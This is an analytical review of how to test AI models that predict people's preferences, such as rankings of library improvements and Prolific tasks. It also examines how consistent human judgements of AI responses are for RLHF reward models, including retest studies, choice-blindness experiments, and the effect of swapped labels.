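| Ellis and Huang | 13 choices | choices between lotteries | 65% correct | 74% correct |
| Abe and colleagues | interview, on top of 255 ratings | ratings of photographs | error of 0.552 | error of 0.549 |

Su and colleagues asked about life in general and then tested specific dilemmas. Deng and colleagues asked more specifically, about the product that the claims described. Ellis and Huang's participants chose between lotteries both times, and many of the second set were slight variations on the first. Information seems to help more when it is closer to what is being predicted, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

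The options also differ in complexity. A lottery consists of amounts and probabilities, and people's choices differ largely because some accept more risk than others. Ellis and Huang found that a standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to a person's 13 choices, predicted 75% of their new choices, about as many as Claude did. Two choices can reveal a good deal about a single trait such as risk tolerance. Library improvements differ in noise, cost, convenience and who benefits, so two choices would leave much more unknown about a person's preferences.

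Testing a model on ratings can also overstate how much personal information helps it rank items. Some people give generous ratings and others harsh ones, and a model can learn this from a few examples. Adding one point to every predicted rating may greatly reduce the error for a generous rater, but it leaves the order of the items unchanged. This may be why one similar example helped Deng and colleagues' twins more with ratings than with rankings. Predicting ratings well is therefore weak evidence that a system can order fifty improvements.

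### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

Many AI assistants let users describe the kind of answers they want, such as accurate, creative or concise ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well these stated preferences match the ratings people give. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, then held several conversations with AI models. A conversation began with one message from the participant, who then scored the replies of as many as four models from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

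Answer length was the strongest influence on ratings that Chen and colleagues measured, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points, after controlling for other features and for which model wrote them. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, and refusals with lower ones.

To test the seven stated priorities against people's ratings, the researchers needed a measure of each attribute. They first tried simple properties of the text, such as how many numbers and capitalised words an answer had per 100 words for "factual and informative". By these measures, people who gave an attribute higher priority did not detectably reward it more in their ratings. The priorities did match the ratings when the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of the model that had written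 each answer. For example, people who prioritised factual answers gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered factual.

The effect was modest. For each standard deviation higher that a person placed an attribute among her priorities, its weight in her ratings rose by 0.93 points when the researchers used other people's opinions, and by 0.08 when they used the text measures. The effect seemed specific to the attribute, because it disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with opinions about a different attribute.

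More concrete statements better indicated what people rewarded. Participants could comment freely after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. The detection rules found only about a fifth of these requests, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

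Personal information did little to improve predictions of which of two answers a person would rate higher. A pooled model, with no information about the individual, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Participants' comments in other conversations were the most useful personal information, but added only 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and demographic information made the predictions slightly worse. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one added 1.11 points.

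Chen and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. *LiteraryTaste* (2025) compared the stated tastes of 60 readers with the choices each reader made in 100 pairs of creative texts, and found the statements of limited use for modelling the choices. PRISM-X, which re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later, found only marginal gains from training models on an individual's data.

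### Why statements and ratings diverge

People may not know everything that drives their ratings, but this is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, their stated priorities should fail to match their ratings however the researchers measured the attributes. The match with other people's opinions counts against this, as do the requests about length. Still, participants perceived longer answers as more factual, so someone could sincerely report that she rewards facts without noticing how much length affects how factual an answer seems to her.

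Chen and colleagues' data better support the explanation that the measures didn't match what people meant. The count of numbers and capitalised words in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual participants found it, so a priority for factual answers could hardly predict the weight on that count, even for someone with perfect self-knowledge. This explanation has a weakness too. Other people's opinions of a model are averages over many raters and answers, so they are steadier than a measure of one text and might have performed better for that reason alone.

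Preferences also depended on context. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, and models lost fewer points for refusing on controversial topics. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. A single statement such as "I like concise answers" can't capture this variation, even if it is accurate on average.

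Mismatched measures and context together account for much of the gap between statements and ratings, but the gains in prediction were also tiny because there were too few conversations per person. People did differ in lasting ways. If the weights on length follow a normal distribution, Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that about 9% of people would on balance prefer shorter answers. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to identify these people. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Correlations were nearly as low even in simulations that included lasting differences of a realistic size.

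Chen and colleagues suggest asking people directly about length and other observable properties, then testing the answers against their later choices. An interviewer following this suggestion would ask the library visitor a question such as "Would you give up Sunday opening for a silent reading room?" instead of "How important is quiet to you?" Her answer might still differ between a weekday morning alone and a Saturday with her daughter, so the interviewer would need to ask about both.

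## Checking a predicted ranking against items people ranked themselves

After the interview, the library has a predicted order for all fifty improvements. To check its accuracy, the library can ask the visitor to rank some of the improvements herself (the *self-ranked subset*). The model orders the same items without seeing her ranking, and the researcher calculates tau between the two orders.

Suppose a person ranks eight improvements, and the model agrees with her on 20 of the 28 pairs. Kendall's tau is then (20 − 8)/28 = 0.43. Whether that is a good score depends on how well a proxy would have done without knowing anything about her.

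### Why beating chance is not enough

Library visitors share many preferences, so a proxy can score well above chance by giving everyone the same popular order. A fairer comparison than chance is the pooled baseline, which in its simplest version orders the items by their average rank among all the other visitors. The average has to exclude the visitor's own ranking, especially in a small sample. With five visitors, her ranking would otherwise make up a fifth of the baseline.

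If an average of 70% of visitors agree with the majority on each pair, the pooled baseline orders about 70% of pairs correctly, which gives a tau of 0.4. The model's tau of 0.43 would then be almost no improvement, despite the ten-minute interview.

The model can do better than the baseline only on pairs that it orders differently from the popular ranking. Suppose it orders a quarter of all pairs differently, and visitors agree with the model on 60% of those. The model is then right on 15% of all pairs where the baseline is wrong, and wrong on 10% where the baseline is right, so its tau is 0.10 higher. If visitors agree with it on only half of the pairs that differ, the two taus are equal, and the changes made to the predicted rankings using the interviews have not improved them.

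*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) shows why accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Language models given detailed information about individuals predicted their answers with an average accuracy of 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. The detailed information improved accuracy modestly over a model with no personal information, and not significantly over one with only demographics. It did improve the correlation between the models' answers and people's own, which measures how well the models captured differences between people, but the correlation remained modest.

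The same model's predictions without the interview are a useful second baseline, but one that can be too easy to beat. Without an interview, the model relies on general assumptions about what library users want, which may be wrong for this library. If the heating has been broken all winter, an interview with any visitor would probably mention it and improve the predictions for everybody. A researcher can test for this by replacing one visitor's transcript with another's. If the predictions for the first visitor hardly get worse, they didn't depend much on anything particular to her.

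The average score can also hide failures for people with unusual tastes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models made predictions close to those they would make for people in general, which keeps the average error low because most people are near the average. The study therefore checked people with low and high scores separately, and found clear signs that predictions were tailored to the individual only for certain models and traits, most convincingly with GPT-4.

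### An experiment with fifty tasks

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, ran a check much like the library's. They recruited 781 people on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants first wrote advice for a friend choosing Prolific tasks for them, including what to avoid. One wanted tasks of under 25 minutes that worked on a phone, and another wanted nothing about animals after a study had shown upsetting material without warning. Participants then ranked 50 tasks that paid $10 to $20 an hour and lasted 5 to 45 minutes, such as memory tests, political surveys and creative writing. They received a bonus for describing their tastes accurately, as judged by their later ranking.

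The tasks first appeared in random order, and participants could move as many as they liked. To measure how thoroughly people had sorted them, Rusak and colleagues calculated the fewest moves that would turn each starting list into the final one. For example, A B C D E becomes C A B D E in one move, because the other four letters keep their order. The minimum is the number of items minus the size of the largest group that kept its original order. In two unrelated orders of 50 tasks, about 11 keep their order by chance, so a full sort takes about 39 moves.

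On average, participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order, so about 31 tasks kept their original relative order. Roughly 90% of the lists were fewer than 34 moves from the starting order, and 34 was the lowest number in 1,000 simulated full sorts. Most people moved their favourites to the top one after another, and some also moved a few tasks to the bottom, but they left much of the middle alone.

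Teams of MBA students used the same interface to rank 31 company projects, knowing that the ranking would determine their work for a semester. They sorted more thoroughly than the online participants, but even with these higher stakes, many left much of the list unsorted. That may have been reasonable, because a team that expects to get one of its favourites gains little from deciding between its 25th and 26th choices.

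### From descriptions to a ranking

Rusak and colleagues used a language model to turn each description into *utilities*, numbers that measure how much a person values each task. They adapted a classic method from economics, in which a person's favourite task has a utility of 1 and her least favourite 0. She might be offered a choice between doing a creative writing task for certain and taking a lottery that gives her favourite task with probability *p* and her least favourite otherwise. If the two options appeal to her equally when *p* is 0.7, the writing task has a utility of 0.7.

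The participants never answered these lottery questions. The model read each description, picked the task that seemed to fit it worst, and estimated *p* for the remaining tasks in small batches. Sorting the tasks by these estimates gave the predicted ranking. The researchers gave the model each participant's actual first choice as the favourite, so the model did not have to predict it.

They left that task out when they compared the two rankings, since it was certain to match. But it could still have helped the model order the other 49. If someone ranked a political survey first, the model might have ranked a survey about the environment highly too, even if her description mentioned neither topic. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the ranking that the model was supposed to predict. Running the model with the favourite but not the description would have shown how much.

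The participants also began ranking just after describing their tastes. Someone who has written that she likes short tasks, and will earn a bonus if her ranking fits, has a reason to rank short tasks higher. This could make her description look more accurate than it would if she ranked the tasks a month later.

The model's rankings were much closer to the participants' own than random orders were. But with 781 participants, even an average tau of 0.02 would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Rusak and colleagues did not compare the model with a pooled baseline, although they could have made one for each participant by averaging the other 780 lists.

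Their simulations suggest that such a baseline would have beaten chance comfortably. They repeatedly drew 50 participants at random and had each one, in random order, claim the task they had ranked highest among those still available. Participants got their top-ranked task only about 17% of the time. The figure would have been 51% if their tastes had been unrelated, because on average about half the tasks are still available when a person's turn comes. Many participants evidently wanted the same tasks, and a model could have predicted some of these popular choices without reading anybody's description.

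### What an unsorted list does to the score

Unsorted lists make a proxy look worse than it is. Suppose a person carefully puts her ten favourite tasks at the top, in order, and leaves the other 40 in random order below them. As with any top-ten list, her answers order 445 of the 1,225 pairs. A proxy that knows her true preferences perfectly will match all 445, but on the other 780 it will match the random order only half the time. Those pairs add nothing to tau on average, so the expected score is

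445/1,225 = 0.36.

A perfect proxy could also score well above or below 0.36 by luck. For one person, the score would usually fall between 0.22 and 0.50. The average depends on how many tasks she sorts:

| Favourites sorted, out of 50 | Pairs she ordered | Expected tau of a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 235 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 445 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 790 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 1,035 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.00 |

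Someone who sorted her top 20 tasks and left the rest would end up about 19 moves from the starting order, the average in the experiment. Even a perfect proxy would score only about 0.64 against her list. (These figures assume that she made no mistakes among the tasks she did sort, which would lower the score further.)

A better language model cannot overcome this limit, because the missing information is about the person's preferences. Comparing against the full list also can't separate good proxies from mediocre ones. A proxy given only her ten favourites, which orders the other 40 at random, will average 0.36, the same as the perfect proxy.

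The pooled baseline also scores lower for the same reason, so comparing it with the proxy remains fair, but the gap between them shrinks. If a proxy's tau is 0.10 higher than the baseline's on every kind of pair, the measured difference will be only 0.036 when people sort ten tasks out of 50, and a researcher could easily conclude that the interview had added nothing.

One solution is to score only the pairs that the person put in order. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) distinguishes two ways of comparing a model's preferences with a user's. *Partial alignment* requires the model to respect every strict preference the user has. *Full alignment* also requires it to be indifferent wherever the user is. For example, someone who wants to stay dry may like an umbrella and a raincoat equally but prefer both to a jacket. A model that always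 picks the raincoat over the umbrella can be partially but not fully aligned with that person.

Partial alignment is the better standard for an unsorted list, because leaving two tasks in their starting order is not evidence that the person likes them equally. The perfect proxy scores 1 when only the 445 ordered pairs are counted. The researcher has to know which pairs the person ordered deliberately. A record of the person's moves helps, but they may have left a task alone because it was already in the right place. The form could instead ask them to draw a line under the last item whose position they considered.

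### Why the model agreed more with people who sorted more

Rusak and colleagues found that people who made more moves had rankings closer to the model's. The number of pairs on which the two rankings disagreed had a correlation of −0.38 with the number of moves and −0.36 with the logarithm of time spent ranking. They infer that careful sorting reflects people's preferences more accurately, so the comparison probably understates how well the model performs.

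The calculation for unsorted lists supports this interpretation. Even if a model estimated everyone's preferences equally accurately, its predictions would match the rankings less closely for people who sorted only five tasks than for people who sorted thirty.

But people who put more effort into ranking may also have put more into their descriptions. *Agentic Interactions* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. People wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold for them, and who wrote the instructions affected the outcomes as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. If careful sorters in Rusak and colleagues' experiment wrote clearer descriptions, the model really did have better information about their preferences. For the others, it may have ordered the tasks badly, and a more complete ranking would only have exposed more of its mistakes.

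People with clear preferences may also find it easier both to describe them and to rank the items. Someone who can't stand long surveys can write that in a sentence and sort the list quickly, while someone who would be happy with almost any task has less to describe and less reason to sort.

Unsorted lists are bound to lower the model's score somewhat, so Rusak and colleagues are right about the direction of the error. The correlation doesn't show how large the error is, because all of these explanations predict that correlation. To separate them, a researcher could compare the two rankings on only each participant's top five tasks, which most people seem to have ordered with some care. If the model still agreed more with the people who had made the most moves, unsorted lists could not be the whole explanation.

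### Letting people choose between the results

Since the lists were an imperfect standard, Rusak and colleagues also tested the model in another way. Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and chose between up to three tasks, without knowing where each had come from. The researchers had placed each participant in a simulated market with 49 others, where each task could go to only one person. Some participants saw the results from a crowded market, in which the others had similar preferences, and some from an uncrowded one. Each of the three tasks came from a different way of allocating them:

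| Method | How it works | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | people take turns in random order and get the best remaining task on their list | the person's own ranking |
| Application game | each person applies for one task, and a lottery decides if several want it | the person's own choice |
| Hylland-Zeckhauser | people spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting tasks | the model's utilities |

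In the uncrowded markets, about 45% of people chose the task from the application game and about 35% chose the one from serial dictatorship, which leaves about 20% for the model-based task. In the crowded markets, the application game's share fell to around 30%, and the model-based task became much more popular. People now chose the serial dictatorship task most often, so the model-based task's share must have been less than about 35%.

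Rusak and colleagues conclude that people prefer matches based on the model to simpler alternatives when competition is strong. Their results support this only when the model is compared with the application game. The most popular tasks in the crowded markets came from serial dictatorship, another simple method, which used people's partly unsorted rankings.

It is also unclear how much the accuracy of the model's utilities contributed to these results. Only the Hylland-Zeckhauser method used those utilities, so the allocation method and the source of preferences changed together. The method may have produced better matches in crowded markets because it handles competition well, even with mediocre utilities. Or the utilities may have been better than the model's 20% share in uncrowded markets suggests. Serial dictatorship needs only rankings, so running it once with people's own rankings and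 once with the model's would have separated the two effects.

The model also already knew each person's top-ranked task, so when it matched someone to that task, their choosing it doesn't show how well the model understood their description. In the uncrowded markets, 63% of participants got their top-ranked task from at least one of the three methods. Rusak and colleagues expect the model to be most useful for tasks in the middle of a person's ranking, but acknowledge that participants mostly had at least one highly ranked task to choose from.

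A more direct test would be to have the person choose between pairs of tasks from the middle of the list that she and the model ranked in opposite orders. If she left both tasks unsorted, her list has them in the right order only half the time. If she chose the task the model ranked higher in, say, 65% of such pairs, this would be good evidence that the model's ranking reflects something about her preferences that her own list doesn't.

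*Benjamin Manning Resume* lists *Taste-as-Program*, a paper by the same three researchers, as in progress in 2026. In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a January 2026 essay on Strange Loop Canon, the economist Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan describe a newer experiment by the group. People described what they wanted in a job and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the lists grew, their effort levelled off and their choices became less stable. According to Imas and Krishnan, the written descriptions worked much better for long lists, because having a model evaluate another option takes almost no effort.

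This makes a model more attractive for long lists, but also harder to check. If people sort about 20 items however long the list is, a perfect proxy will average 0.64 on a list of 50 and 0.36 on a list of 100. A fall in agreement as the list grows could therefore come entirely from the human rankings.

### How many items to rank

A researcher can avoid unsorted lists by asking for fewer items, since most people will properly sort eight improvements. The drawback is that short lists give less precise results. If a proxy orders *n* items at random, the standard deviation of tau is

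√[2(2n + 5) / 9n(n − 1)].

The last column of the table below gives the number of people whose scores a researcher would have to average to bring the standard error down to 0.05:

| Items ranked | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau by chance | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 97 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 34 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.16 | 11 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.10 | 4 |

With eight items, a random order has a tau of 0.5 or more about 5% of the time. The library visitor's tau of 0.43 is therefore consistent with both random ordering and a model that predicts her preferences quite well.

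The 28 pairs among eight items give less information than 28 separate questions would, because the pairs share items. If the model mistakenly ranks new carpet first, it may be wrong about all seven pairs that include carpet. With 28 unrelated pairs, the standard deviation would be 0.19 instead of 0.29.

Comparing the model with a pooled baseline takes many more people than comparing it with chance, since the difference is usually smaller. Suppose the model's tau is 0.05 higher than the baseline's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across people. A study would need about 280 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 30 people, the model could easily appear worse than the baseline.

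Each extra item therefore makes the score more precise, up to the point where people stop sorting. A list of ten or twelve items is probably a reasonable compromise when a researcher can recruit a few hundred people. To assess the model for a single visitor, the library would have to ask her for a much longer ranking, which it was trying to avoid.

### Which items to rank

The choice of items can affect the score as much as the quality of the proxy does. Suppose a proxy correctly orders 95% of easy pairs, such as Saturday opening against the bicycle rack, and 60% of close ones. If a fifth of the pairs in the check are easy, it gets 67% right overall and tau is 0.34. If four-fifths are easy, it gets 88% right and tau is 0.76.

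Prolific, the company behind the research website, predicted which of two AI responses people would pick and was right 66% of the time overall. Predicting their choice was easy when one response was clearly better, but much harder when the two were close.

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, show how much the selection can matter even when the true order is known. They simulated students with known preferences between course schedules. One language model turned each student's preferences into a written description, and another read the description and answered questions on the student's behalf. A system that predicted the student's preferences then learned from these answers, in addition to a standard form that the simulated student had filled in with realistic mistakes. Here is how closely its rankings matched the true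 order:

| Schedules in the check | Tau with the form only | Tau with the model's answers added |
|---|---|---|
| All test schedules | 0.266 | 0.389 |
| The student's top tenth | 0.121 | 0.283 |

The top schedules were harder to rank, probably because they were all good, but the improvement was larger among them, at 0.162 compared with 0.123. Checking the full range would have made the system look more accurate but understated how much the descriptions helped with the schedules students cared about most.

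Letting the visitor rank only her favourites can also make a proxy look more accurate than it is. If the researcher only checks whether her favourites are near the top of the predicted list, the proxy can do well by ranking popular items highly. The check also can't detect an item she hates in third place, because she never ranked it.

Items that came up in the interview are the most misleading ones to check against. If the visitor has said that she wants longer hours more than desks, the model can order that pair correctly just from the transcript. Suppose it correctly orders 95% of the 28 pairs among the eight improvements she discussed, 75% of the 336 pairs with one discussed improvement, and 60% of the 861 pairs with none. Tau would be 0.90 for the eight discussed improvements but 0.30 for the whole list.

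Comparing the model with a baseline pooled from other visitors' rankings partly corrects for easy pairs, because the baseline also gets right the pairs on which everyone agrees. The comparison doesn't correct for items the visitor discussed in the interview. The baseline doesn't use what the visitor said, so the model will beat it by a wide margin on those items, where it had the least to infer.

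Researchers using existing ratings can keep the two sets of items apart. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) builds a profile of each user from 80% of the ratings in a dataset and has a language model judge only items from the other 20%. This is harder in an interview, because people bring up whatever they like.

The library could draw ten improvements at random before the interview and keep the selection hidden from the interviewer and the model. Every pair on the full list then has the same chance of being in the check, so the expected tau is the same as for all fifty improvements, if the visitor would put the ten in the same order when ranking the full list. One or two of the ten will probably come up in the interview. Removing them would make the check stricter, but it would then cover only improvements the visitor hadn't mentioned.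 The library can report the score with and without them.

It also has to decide when she should rank the ten improvements. If she ranks them before the interview, they will be on her mind and she will probably talk about them. If she ranks them straight afterwards, she may make her ranking fit what she has just said. Waiting a few days after the interview reduces both problems, although some visitors won't come back.

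## How stable people's judgements of AI responses are

AI developers use people's preferences to train their systems, in a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores responses. They usually do this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. They then train the AI system to write responses that score well.

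A preference dataset needs only a prompt, two responses and a record of which one somebody preferred, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes. Some datasets contain several judgements of each pair, but from different people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two of these, one with four people per pair and the other with three to five. If two people pick the first response and two pick the second, they may have different tastes, or all four may be close to guessing. Asking the same people again would help distinguish these cases.

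Researchers rarely check whether people would give the same judgement twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often people agreed with their own earlier labels. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes the same gap in studies that use human ratings as the standard for AI judges. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire on how reliable an AI system seems, had each participant rate a conversation once and left repeat ratings to future work. It argues that a rating expresses the participant's own impression, which a second rater can't supply. That is a good reason not to use a second rater, but the same participant could still have rated the conversation twice.

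Abercrombie and colleagues also had sixteen people label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, for example by deciding whether a message was offensive. People gave a text the same label both times in 74.2% of cases. The least consistent person did so 67.5% of the time and the most consistent 81.5%, so a few careless people don't explain the result. But the researchers had deliberately chosen texts that earlier raters disagreed about, and none of the tasks involved comparing AI responses.

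### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data. In PRISM, where people rated AI responses from 1 to 100, they found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated responses to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of those pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%). In the most striking case, one PRISM participant said hello to an AI model three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

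Some of these differences may be real preferences, since only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. The researchers selected pairs whose scores differed by 15 points before checking which had identical responses, so the 65 pairs don't show how often people score the same response differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. It fits better with a second count in their appendix, which used the same threshold and found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%). PRISM participants rated responses in groups of up to four, and the 29,347 responses that Chen and colleagues analysed would make about 44,000 within-group pairs if every group were full. This suggests that the second count mostly compares responses from the same group. If it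 does, a 15-point difference usually just means that someone preferred one model's answer to another's.

For their closest analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues kept 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model, but the competing responses may have differed. A person could reasonably give a plain greeting a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside an error message.

The PluriHarms figure includes differences that the researchers expected. It comes from 100 people and seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. According to the appendix, about 106 of the 240 large differences went in the expected direction. The other three pairs, which made the same request in different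 words, are better evidence:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Hardly anyone thought the first pair harmful, and few people changed their rating much. On the second, many people changed their rating, but the changes cancelled out and the averages stayed almost the same. On the third, the average fell by 15 points, so one wording evidently alarmed people more than the other. One person rated the two versions 100 and 0. Asking more people would reduce the random variation in the second pair but would not remove the effect of wording in the third.

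Ghafouri and colleagues then classified their 44 PRISM cases by likely cause. They counted 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences that people had constructed while answering, four as mistakes such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled preference. All 44 were in the analysis because the ratings were inconsistent, so the 57% is a share of inconsistencies and not of all ratings. If the 44 cases came from 100 repeated ratings, the 25 would make up 25% of the total. If they came from 1,000, they would make up 2.5%. (Some people without an opinion will also give similar scores twice by luck, and the analysis leaves them out.)

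The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of the content. They counted all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the different scores. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Nobody asked the participants why their scores had changed.

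### Whether the inconsistency matters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans in one direction, in reply to the view that existing methods work well enough because random mistakes cancel out when developers combine many judgements. The less consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did.

However, this comparison measures how much a person's ratings vary among different prompts on the same theme, relative to random groups of that person's ratings, rather than whether people repeat their answers. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons 100 will tend to look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions. Strict raters could therefore appear more consistent even if they were no better at repeating their answers.

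A stronger objection is that developers could use statistical models that estimate how noisy each rater and each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that such models would still treat having no preference as a noisy measurement of a preference. This may not matter much, since a good model would give almost no weight to raters who guess. Wording that pushes most people in the same direction, as in the reactor prompts, is a more serious problem for these models because its effect doesn't look like noise.

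Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but this is weak evidence against inattention because Atsusaka and Kim found that people who pass one check often fail another. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that RLHF may matter less as developers use more tasks with checkable answers, though they expect human judgements to remain central to safety training and evaluation.

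They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. To find out, a project with 10,000 judgements could repeat 5% of its items, which they estimate would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Asking again after three days

A planned retest avoids the uncertainty about what counts as a repeat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model had written both, one with access to personal information about the participant and one without. They could call either response "much better" or "slightly better", or say that the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers:

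| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68% |

People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, even if we treat every answer as independent. With only ten people, one or two erratic participants could have produced much of the gap. The 24 answers that didn't match may not all be reversals, because in some cases the participant may have judged the responses to be about the same the second time.

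The researchers selected pairs in which personal information substantially changed the response. Pairs of nearly identical responses would probably have produced less agreement. But participants were judging answers to their own questions, which they presumably understood better and cared about more than a paid rater would a stranger's.

Most of the inconsistency in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) also involved ties. In the study, 33 students judged pairs of AI responses in two ways, once by choosing between them and once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5. A student's two verdicts (first response, second response or no preference) matched 60% of the time and directly contradicted each other 12% of the time. In the remaining 28%, the student had a preference under one method but not the other. Some of these mismatches come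 from the scale, since two responses that both deserve a 4 may not be equally good.

Two students who compared the same responses gave the same verdict 59% of the time. Changing the method therefore affected exact agreement about as much as changing the person. Ties also accounted for most of the disagreement in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas. Its two human raters gave the same verdict on 44% of pairs and contradicted each other on 10%.

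A changed judgement can also be an improvement. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 71 of their own conversations with AI systems, then rated them again an average of about 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed. In a retest, the lower rating would count as unreliable, even though the participant was better informed the second time. High first ratings also have more room to fall than to rise, so some of the decline may not come from experience.

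### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a researcher misreports their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, a new page showed the response they had supposedly selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed this out in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%).

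Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu's participants often praised the response they had rejected. One had picked an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

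The explanations varied, though:

| Explanation after a swap | Cases |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 |
| Described the response the person had really chosen | 69 |
| Described the response on the page | 42 |
| Too vague to match either response | 71 |

The 42 explanations in the third row show that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made. A written explanation is therefore poor evidence of why someone chose a response, and a developer shouldn't treat it as proof that the recorded choice is right. But the 69 explanations in the second row suggest that people often remembered something about their original choice without noticing, or at least without mentioning, that the page showed something else. Nine people who had not objected to any of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. (Language models classified the explanations, and Wu checked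 the results.)

Wu takes the experiment as evidence that preferences between AI responses are unstable. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because participants never chose between the same two responses again. Suppose someone picks the more accurate of two answers about Columbus, forgets the exact text within seconds and then fails to notice the swap. If she saw both answers again, she might pick the same one every time. Forgetting which text she chose is weak evidence that she had no good reason for choosing it. People missed 91% of the swaps, but this is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because normal data collection doesn't swap anybody's choices.

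### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu also examined what happens to a reward model if some labels are wrong. The experiment used 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them. Wu then tested the trained models on 8,552 other pairs, whose labels stayed as they were. *Pairwise accuracy* was the share of these pairs in which the model gave the preferred response a higher score. The results for the smaller of two models were:

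| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Pairs ordered differently from the model with no swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. Swapping about 16% of labels halved it for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one.

The Bradley-Terry model shows why the gap can shrink while accuracy barely changes. Suppose people prefer response A to B 90% of the time. If a researcher swaps 20% of the labels at random, A will win in

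0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the training data. The gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, which falls from 2.2 to 1.0. A still has the higher score, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. Random swaps reverse the expected order only if they affect more than half the labels.

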